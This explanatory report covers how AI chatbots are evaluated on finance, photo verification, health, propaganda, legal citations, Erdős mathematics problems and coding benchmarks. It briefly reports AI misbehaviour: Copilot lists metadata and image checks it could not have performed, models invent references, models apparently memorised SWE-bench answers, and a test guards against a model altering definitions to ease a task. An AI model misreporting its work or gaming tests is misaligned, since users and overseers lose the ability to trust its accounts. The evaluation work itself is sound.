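The tools did best on three questions, which asked for the value of the state pension, an explanation of equity release and advice on clearing debts. The pension question needs a current figure too, so current figures are not always a problem. Which? found that the tools did better when an answer was easy to find online. The best savings rate is harder to find because it means comparing many providers' latest offers.

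Google objected that 15 queries are not a representative sample. This makes the ranking doubtful, since another 15 questions could easily change the order of tools only a few points apart. It doesn't excuse the individual errors, because anyone can look up the correct tax rate. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results when the company tested it with search enabled. An outsider would need the exact prompts and settings to investigate that claim.

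### Two kinds of photograph

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from publicly available material, tests models on geolocation, or working out where a photo was taken. In 2023, it found that the chatbots Bing and Bard could not do this reliably. In June 2025, it asked 20 models to locate 25 unpublished holiday photos. According to DCOD's *Les LLMs surpassent-ils Google Lens en géolocalisation visuelle ?* (2025), models often beat Google's image search tool, Lens, in towns or when the photo contained writing. One ChatGPT model placed a snowy Japanese road in the right region from its signs and crash barriers. Grok placed a Swiss field in the Netherlands, apparently because of the user's name.

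Two months later, Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reused 20 of the photos and dropped the five that an earlier article had published. Scores ran from 0 for no attempt to 10 for a correct and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or trail. Google's AI Mode did best. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the earlier OpenAI model that had won in June. For a photo of a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high named the street, while GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. On five of the hardest photos, GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, was no more accurate than o4-mini-high.

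The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University set a task that looks very similar. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes how researchers gave ten news photographs to seven chatbots, including o4-mini-high and GPT-5, in the summer of 2025. They asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. Only 14 of 280 answers had the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, getting all three right just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot received 40 of the queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six chatbots gave about three between them.

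GPT-5 was therefore worse than o4-mini-high at placing holiday photos but better at tracing press photos, perhaps because the two tasks call for different methods. An unpublished holiday photo has no copy online, so the model has to work from plants, buildings and signs. A published photo is easier to trace with a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run one. The other chatbots generally searched for a written description of the photo, but many photos fit the same description. As a result, o4-mini-high confused a kitchen wrecked by an earthquake in Morocco with one shelled in Ukraine.

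All seven chatbots labelled at least one genuine photo as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabelled six. Every photo was genuine, so the test doesn't measure how well chatbots detect fakes.

Together, the tests support using a chatbot to find clues in a photo, such as a blurred shop sign, for a person to verify, but not relying on it for the photo's date, photographer or authenticity. Even its account of how it reached an answer needs checking. Copilot attributed a photo of an earthquake in Myanmar to a "John Smith" in Moscow, and its response listed the file's metadata and several image searches as confirmation. The Tow Center had uploaded a screenshot without that metadata. A fact-checker would know to look for the metadata, but other readers might take the list of checks as proof.

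### Health questions

In February 2025, Tiller and six colleagues tested the free versions of five chatbots in areas of health where misinformation is common. They published the results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the models as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, all long since overtaken by newer models.

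Each chatbot got ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Business Day reports that half were closed questions, such as "Does red meat cause cancer?", and half were open, such as "What exercises are best for building endurance?" Two experts per subject rated the answers using predefined criteria. They called an answer problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

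BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* gives enough of the counts to work out the rest.

| Rating | Closed questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 75 (60%) | 51 (41%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 41 (33%) | 34 (27%) |
| Highly problematic | 9 (7%) | 40 (32%) |
| All answers | 125 | 125 |

Answer length may explain part of the difference. Open questions typically asked for a list, and one dangerous item can make a whole list unsafe. If each item had an independent 5% chance of being bad, a ten-item list would contain at least one bad item about 40% of the time. Someone who asks for ten supplements therefore has reason to check all ten, or to ask about one at a time.

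The researchers wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. In The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, gives the example "Which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer?", which presupposes that some can. He says the error rates are probably higher than people would get with neutral wording. Because the study used old models and loaded questions, the 20% of answers rated highly problematic can't be used to estimate how often a current chatbot gives such answers in ordinary use.

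The differences between subjects are more useful, though also uncertain. Chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of answers were still problematic, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Eickhoff points out that vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of research. But each subject had its own questions, and some sets may have been more misleading than others.

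BMJ Group's press release needs correcting where it says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. The Straits Times gives the same 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree, which fits the statistics in the paper's abstract. Those statistics imply about 15 highly problematic answers from Grok.

Smaller tests cover newer models. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about injuries to part of the wrist. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made an inaccurate or misleading statement in four of 11 answers. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none, but with only 11 answers each, their failure rates could be as high as 24%. None of the 44 answers met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice.

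References were still a weakness in a test of chatbots on rosacea, a skin condition. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. In Tiller's older test, no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list in 25 attempts. It makes sense to look up every medical reference a chatbot gives, even if it names a respected journal.

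Tests by specialists can also overstate how well a chatbot will work for patients. Eickhoff describes a February 2026 study in Nature Medicine in which chatbots working alone got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time. In another study he describes, 21 models suggested the right set of possible diagnoses in fewer than 20% of cases when given only basic details such as age and symptoms. Accuracy rose above 90% when examination findings and laboratory results were added. An entry in a medical map therefore needs to state how much information the tester supplied.

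### Regional history and foreign propaganda

Knowledge of a place can matter as much as professional training. In *When chatbots become ‘answer engines’*, Mehmeti (2026) describes a 2025 study she led at Action for Democratic Society, the organisation behind the Hibrid.info project. Her team asked ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice 100 questions, many of them about Kosovo and the Western Balkans. They asked each question in a new chat, fact-checked the answers, compared their meanings and interviewed experts to help interpret them.

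Most answers were broadly accurate, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most consistent. Alice refused or evaded questions more often. Even accurate answers can differ in what they emphasise, and a reader who doesn't know the region may not notice what is missing. For a contested question, a map should include notes on refusals and framing as well as accuracy figures.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Compared with ordinary search engines, chatbots left users exposed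 to unchallenged falsehoods less often, and the AI summaries above search results did so more often. For these questions, the summaries would be a poor way to check a chatbot's answer.

### A list of failures in court

In law, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a large public record of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. In one early entry, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

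The list held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, by Vaquill's account. A threefold rise in less than ten months might suggest that AI tools are getting worse, but the number of cases depends on several things:

C = N × e × (1 − v) × d.

Here C is the number of cases listed, N is the number of filings that lawyers or other litigants prepare with AI, e is the share of drafts in which the AI invents something, v is the share of those drafts that people correct before filing, and d is the share of the remaining bad filings that end up in a listed decision. Suppose people prepare a million filings with AI and d is 20%. The list will gain 2,000 cases if the AI invents something in 10% of drafts and people correct 90% of those, but also if the AI invents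 something in only 1% of drafts and nobody checks them. The list gives C, but none of the four numbers on the other side of the equation.

Its contents also depend on what courts can easily detect. A clerk can search for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but spotting a misstatement of a real case requires reading the case. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 entries. That figure is a share of known failures, not the rate at which AI invents citations, and it doesn't prove that invented citations are the most common error.

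The list is still good evidence of where people needed to check, and ample reason for lawyers to look up every citation and read the passage they intend to rely on. To estimate a failure rate, they need a test that also counts the good answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test by Magesh and colleagues that found invented or otherwise false content at rates of 17% to 33% in specialised legal research tools. Even these tools, which are built for the profession and retrieve documents before answering, need checking. Full Fact's record of 39 major errors over five months also counts only failures, so it doesn't give a rate either.

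### How good are the graders?

The four main tests differ in the number of questions and in how much they leave to the graders' judgement.

| Test | Questions per tool | How graders decided | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 15 | Marks for five qualities | Free, 2026 |
| Bellingcat | 20 photos for most models | 0 to 10 for accuracy and precision | Some paid, August 2025 |
| Tow Center | 10 photos | Location, date and photographer all had to be right | Some with research modes switched on, summer 2025 |
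| Tiller and colleagues | 50 | Two experts per subject, predefined criteria | Free, February 2025 |

Testing free versions makes sense when the advice is for the general public, because many people use nothing else. Specialists who pay for a better version need results for that version.

The photo tests had known answers, so graders had relatively little to disagree about. Judging whether financial or medical advice is good enough is harder, and even experts disagree. In the study of patients and physicians, 15 of the 16 flagged answers were flagged by only one physician each, and the other by two. The share of potentially harmful answers is 16% if one flag is enough and 1% if a majority is required.

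Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (P − C)/(1 − C).

P is the share of paired verdicts that match, and C is now the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians raised only 17 flags in 300 verdicts. Their verdicts matched 89% of the time, but with flags that rare, chance alone would also produce 89%, so kappa is about zero. Each physician may have spotted a real danger that the others missed, but the flags alone can't establish that.

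Graders can agree much more closely. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers used predefined criteria to judge 300 answers about nerve pain caused by diabetes, and reached a kappa of 0.874 for safety. Clear criteria probably helped, but graders who share a mistaken belief can also agree on a wrong verdict.

*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* recommends at least three expert graders for systems built for public health, at least one of whom did not help build the system. Hiding the models' names also helps, since graders may favour a product they like. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecology experts rated 90 answers labelled only with codes. *Almanac* notes that complete blinding is impossible when each system has a recognisable style.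 A small group can still copy the answers into plain text, remove the names and shuffle the order with little effort.

Experts can also provide a baseline by doing the task themselves. Georgia Tech (2026) describes a test in which some of the world's top geolocators each received 500 images and recorded the reasons for their answers. Georgia Tech reports that the team was 96% accurate and the best model 90%, but the models gave vague explanations or none. A model's wrong guesses are therefore harder to catch, because there is little reasoning to check.

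Experts sometimes do worse than chatbots. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* applied the same marking scheme to both groups' answers about weight-loss surgery and classed 17% of the experts' answers and 5% of the chatbots' as incorrect. Answers that left out key information counted as incorrect, which may have penalised experts who wrote briefly. Still, a single expert used to check a chatbot can also be wrong, so when the two disagree, it is safer to consult the current clinical guideline than to assume that either is right.

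## What happened when mathematicians kept a public record of AI attempts?

Mathematicians have kept an unusually careful public record of how AI does on one collection of open problems. It has helped that they can usually settle disagreements about an answer, because a proof either holds or has a gap that someone can point to. Physicians who disagree about a chatbot's advice may have no way to settle who is right.

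The problems come from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often offering cash prizes for solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website for them in early 2023, mainly for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved. In August 2025, he added a comment section, and a community formed around it. Credentials mattered little there. When Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted some progress on a problem that autumn, Terence Tao, probably the best-known mathematician alive, replied that the argument had a flaw. After a quick exchange, van Doorn convinced him that the argument was correct.

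The site's "open" label is weaker than it sounds, because it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution without finding one (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had actually found solutions that other people had already published and Bloom had missed. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an online summary, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI conceded the point and Weil deleted his post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but anyone who took the claim as evidence that GPT-5 could do original mathematics would have relied on it for the wrong kind of task.

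The episode drew much more attention to Bloom's site, and Tao set up a community wiki to track what AI had contributed. At first the wiki had separate tables for new solutions, rediscoveries of published ones, literature searches, formalised proofs and joint work by people and AI. Marks showed whether a result was full, partial or failed, and unreviewed claims went into a holding category. *Reading the Erdős Testbed*, an anonymous set of slides, describes a later layout that records who did the mathematics (AI alone, for example, or AI building on published work), what else AI helped with, and the status of the result. That layout has separate labels for full solutions, "candidate solutions" and arguments with major gaps. Under either layout, GPT-5's ten finds would count as literature searches.

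The wiki includes caveats about drawing general conclusions from it. Some problems are open only because hardly anyone has tried them, and the collection ranges from curiosities to questions central to their fields. The literal wording of some problems differs from what Erdős meant. The wiki is also subject to selection bias, so dividing its successes by its entries does not give a success rate.

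### Problem #728

Problem #728 shows how many separate judgements go into one entry. It involves factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2, and 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times 7! × 5!.

The question is trivial without further conditions. If b = n, the gap equals a and the two products are identical, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. Erdős evidently wanted something harder, but the wording on the site didn't make clear what he meant.

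According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a program made by the startup Harmonic, had translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The forum's users agreed on what the problem should ask and classed the result as only a partial answer. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version.

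The proof keeps a and b well below n and shows that, for any positive constants C₁ < C₂, infinitely many examples have a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The task is then to find m for which the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). In the example above, m is 5 and k is 2, and 21 divides 252. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. A counting argument then shows that some m produces enough carries for every relevant prime, while none of the k numbers just above m is divisible by an unusually high power of any of these primes.

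Forum users still had to establish who had done the work and whether it was new. Some thought a human observation had led to the second proof. Barreto said it had not, and Tao vouched for the result's autonomy. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none. When Tao announced the result, he called it "more or less" autonomous and noted that similar results, proved by similar methods, already existed. On 11 January, the mathematician Carl Pomerance wrote on the forum that he could get a similar result by modifying an argument from one of his earlier papers, and then wrote it up.

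Lean had verified that the proof was correct, forum participants had decided which problem it needed to solve, and a literature search had suggested that the solution was new. Recording only "solved" would hide how much less certain the solution's novelty was than its correctness.

An earlier claim failed only because the result was not new. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to #333, which he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. The claim about #281 took longer to correct. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling the solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues later included #281 among the results that turned out to repeat published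 work, although a table in the same paper still lists it as an autonomous solution.

### What a computer check settles

Lean can find errors that people miss. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalised. The researchers noticed a gap in ChatGPT's draft only after the formal proof was finished, where a rule meant to give every number a different partner did not do so. They were puzzled, because Lean had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had changed the rule to one that worked.

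But Lean checks only the statement someone gives it, so a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the intended problem. A formal proof may also repeat an old result. Formalising can take far more effort than the original argument. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page AI proof about distances between points became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised.

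### Autonomy against difficulty

By January 2026, the wiki had enough entries for Tao to see that the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less original the result tended to be. The entries ranged from short solutions that AI produced alone, mostly by standard techniques, to hard research papers in which mathematicians worked mostly by traditional means and used AI for chores such as code, references and pictures. AI improvements to existing solutions fell between these, followed by moderately difficult results to which people and AI each contributed important steps.

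The January trade-off was more useful than a count of solved problems to a mathematician deciding what to delegate, but it described the models of that time and soon needed updating. In the spring, Price used a language model on #1196, which people had worked on for 60 years. Physics World reports that the model's proof took less than a page and didn't use the approach everyone else had taken. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946, and nine mathematicians published a companion paper confirming the proof.

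### How many attempts fail?

In a post on 17 January, Tao (2026) observed that people have little reason to report that an AI made no progress, and that such reports rarely spread. He recommended a record, started by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, of both failures and successes. From this record, he estimated the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two". With just over 600 problems open, that would mean roughly 6 to 12 successes, enough to produce regular headlines.

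Their site, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, uses nine review labels. Reviewers can mark an attempt as incorrect, trivial, partial, plausible, accepted, already known or a "technicality", which answers the problem as written but misses the intended one. The other two labels, "unreviewed" and "flagged", are for attempts still waiting for a review. The site also uses "solved" for any attempt that contains a claimed solution, so a count of those entries measures how often models produce claimed solutions. The 1% to 2% figure is only a rough guide because it depends on which attempts volunteers contributed and reviewed.

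From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research program based on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems still marked open. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks its answers in ordinary language, and people then graded the answers that passed.

| Stage | Problems left | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Marked open on Bloom's site | 700 | 100% |
| Verifier judged the answer possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
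| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new and solving the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

The success rate is 9% or 0.3%, depending on what counts as a success. The middle of the table matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on the program. Of the 200 verifier-approved answers that people graded, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. People graded only answers the verifier had approved, so the figures can't show how many good answers it rejected.

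Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved the wrong problem. Some statements on the site contained mistakes, and one accurately copied a version that Erdős himself had got wrong. More often, a technical term had several meanings, and the researchers hadn't told Aletheia which one the site used. This suggests that giving the model the definitions along with the question would be an easy precaution in any field.

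The slowest step was working out whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had published it before. The count of new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts looked further. One "open" problem had already been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't know they had settled a question of Erdős's. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without credit. They judged that none of the five new results would merit a research paper by itself.

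A second Google DeepMind team built a program that searched for Lean proofs of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements covered seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. The 2.5% rate (9 of 353) is therefore a rate for formal statements rather than problems.

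### From a record to a controlled test

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August 2026 essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sorted his objections into four shortcomings and added a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models. They then designed a test, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, to address all five.

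| Shortcoming | What the test does about it |
|---|---|
| People announce successes and not failures | Fixes the problems in advance and reports every result |
| Attempts and computing costs are often secret | Allows one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours |
| Nobody knows how much people helped | Has the model work alone, in a published set-up |
| The solution may already exist in the literature | Uses only problems that were open in August 2026 |
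| Different models try different problems | Gives every model the same problems and budget |

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 problems then open on his site. He had criticised using the whole collection as a benchmark because its problems vary so much. Each model had to prove or disprove every conjecture in Lean, with no internet access but with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program checked that a submitted proof addressed exactly the original statement, in case the model had altered a definition to make the task easier.

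A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. With only 68 tries, the Wilson interval for the success rate extends up to 10% for Astra and 5% for each of the others. Epoch AI also ran extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, which help show whether the two successes were luck.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
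|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, each tried two to five times | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra had resolved #74 and #126 in the main run, and it succeeded on every other attempt at them too, always for less than $300, so its advantage on these two is probably real. It can solve the remaining three, but not reliably, and anyone who tried them once might well have concluded that it couldn't.

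One of the three, a disproof of #1, nearly counted in the main score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test estimated its costs using an older model's rates, which were about half of Astra's. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof because it had cost $405. If they had counted it, the score would have been 4%.

A list of successes also leaves out the cost of failures. Astra's two successes in the main run cost $465 together, while a full run, including 66 failures at $300 each, costs about $20,000, more than forty times as much. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an announcement from August 2026, OpenAI put the cost of the computing needed to find its ten solutions at roughly $2,000, a figure that covers only successes. To judge what another open problem would cost, a reader would also need to know how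 many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, and Epoch AI notes that companies have disclosed little about such experiments.

The 3% score could understate a model's mathematical ability, because the model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. Bloom's choice of problems also reflects his tastes. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and a single new idea might settle several of them.

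### Problems with answers nobody has posted

First Proof, another project, uses experts as judges instead of formalising proofs. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never posted online, so an answer exists and a model can't have seen it. In the first round, in February 2026, companies tried their own systems on ten problems, and the best results were five or six accepted solutions. For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. Besides correctness, they judged originality, clarity and citations, which a Lean check doesn't cover.

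For seven of the ten problems, referees considered at least one solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Tao reports computing costs of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The seven successes are pooled across four systems, so they don't show that any one system could solve seven. With only ten problems, the confidence interval for the success rate is also wide, from 40% to 89%.

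The contrast with Astra's 3% comes largely from the choice of problems. Every First Proof problem had a short proof that a person had already found, whereas Bloom picked conjectures that had mostly resisted experts for decades. First Proof is therefore more relevant to a mathematician who wants help with a step in a paper, and Bloom's list to one who hopes to settle a famous conjecture. Neither result is much evidence of how reliable a model is on a student's homework.

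### The record in late 2026

Epoch AI (2026) reports that people, AI systems or both have solved 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list since August. That 25% combines everyone's efforts, with no limit on attempts or cost, so it is not any single model's score. Once the solutions enter training data, a fair comparison will have to leave those problems out. This was not yet a concern as of 29 October, because no model that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cutoff later than June.

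Companies have also begun to disclose more. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, grouped into 372 families of results, and said that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each family settled one problem, the model claimed a result on about 9% of the problems it attempted. The share it got right could be much lower, because roughly half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that a checking program called OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 manuscripts listed in one comparison. Liu's group built OSVerify and chose those examples to show what it can do, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest.

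Some newer claims are too long for anyone to read in full. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. He released a short explanatory note and a Lean formalisation reportedly 17 million lines long. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and nobody had independently checked it when Liu wrote. An earlier Navier–Stokes result from OpenAI had passed Lean's check, but mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one. A claim at this stage would be a candidate solution under the wiki's later layout.

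### What other fields would have to do without

Financial advisers and physicians have nothing like Lean. Programmers come closest because they can run automatic tests, but those cover only the cases someone thought to include. Mathematics also has numbered problems that stay the same for decades, and a correct proof remains correct, whereas the right answer to a capital gains tax question may change with the next budget.

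The other advantage is a supply of experts who check strangers' work for free, but even mathematics is running short of them. Tao writes that sites such as Bloom's hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to confirm. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to do his own work.

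The wiki's way of sorting results needs no special technology, though. A group of housing advisers could use separate labels for answers that are wrong, answers that are right about a different question, and answers that nobody has checked. If only two advisers have time to review, they would do better to run a planned test they can finish checking than to invite the public to submit whatever they find.

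## How does community testing compare with benchmarks?

If the housing advisers give several chatbots the same questions and mark the answers by a rule they set in advance, they have made a small benchmark. Community testing and benchmarks therefore overlap, but they typically differ in these ways.

| | Typical benchmark | Typical community testing |
|---|---|---|
| What is sampled | A fixed set of tasks, often ones that are easy to collect and mark | Tasks from people's own work, tilted towards the ones they choose to report |
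| Who defines success | The designers, in advance | The user or group, sometimes after seeing the answer |
| Repeatability | Good if the settings are published | Poor unless testers record the prompt, version and settings |
| Comparing models | Every model gets the same tasks | Different people try different models on different tasks |
| Training on the test | A serious risk once tasks and answers are public | A smaller risk for new or private tasks, but a serious one for famous prompts |

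A benchmark's main advantage is that the number of problems is known. A score of 80% on 500 problems means 400 successes, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 83%. Informal testing rarely allows that calculation, which is why Epoch AI fixed its list of conjectures in advance when it tested Erdős problems. Other people can also repeat a benchmark. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes reproducing OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.4 before running its own evaluations.

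These advantages depend on sound tasks and correct marking. In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in two of the best-known tests of programming ability.

### When the marking is wrong

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the issue and changes the code. Hidden tests check whether the change fixes the issue without breaking anything else. OpenAI released this set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the ones they found faulty. Three engineers reviewed each problem.

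OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functionality that the description left out.

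OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, but the audit left out 362 problems. If no model could legitimately pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so faulty problems may explain much of the remaining gap to 100%.

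OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. This is strong evidence that the models had seen benchmark material in training, but it doesn't show how many points that added to their scores.

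OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a user of the forum LessWrong posted *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit, done with Claude's help, of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task was to provide a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. The tests for another task required a wrong answer because they came from a version of the project that still contained a bug.

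OpenAI's own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, came months later. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgements, classing 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. In a separate review with five engineers per task, the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

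The faults push scores in both directions, because strict tests reject correct work and lenient tests accept incomplete work. A reader therefore can't correct a score by adding or subtracting 30%. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes came from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 105.

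The LessWrong user could find these faults because the tasks and tests were public. Nobody can audit a private "golden prompt" in the same way.

### What a vote measures

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, combines users' own prompts with a shared ranking. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, or for a tie. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score R. On LMArena's scale, and leaving ties aside, the probability that model A beats model B is

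P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. Its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which puts it 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, above B. If B also wins 60 of 100 votes against C, A is about 141 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

That prediction relies on several assumptions set out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The comparisons must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. Preferences must also be consistent, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C.

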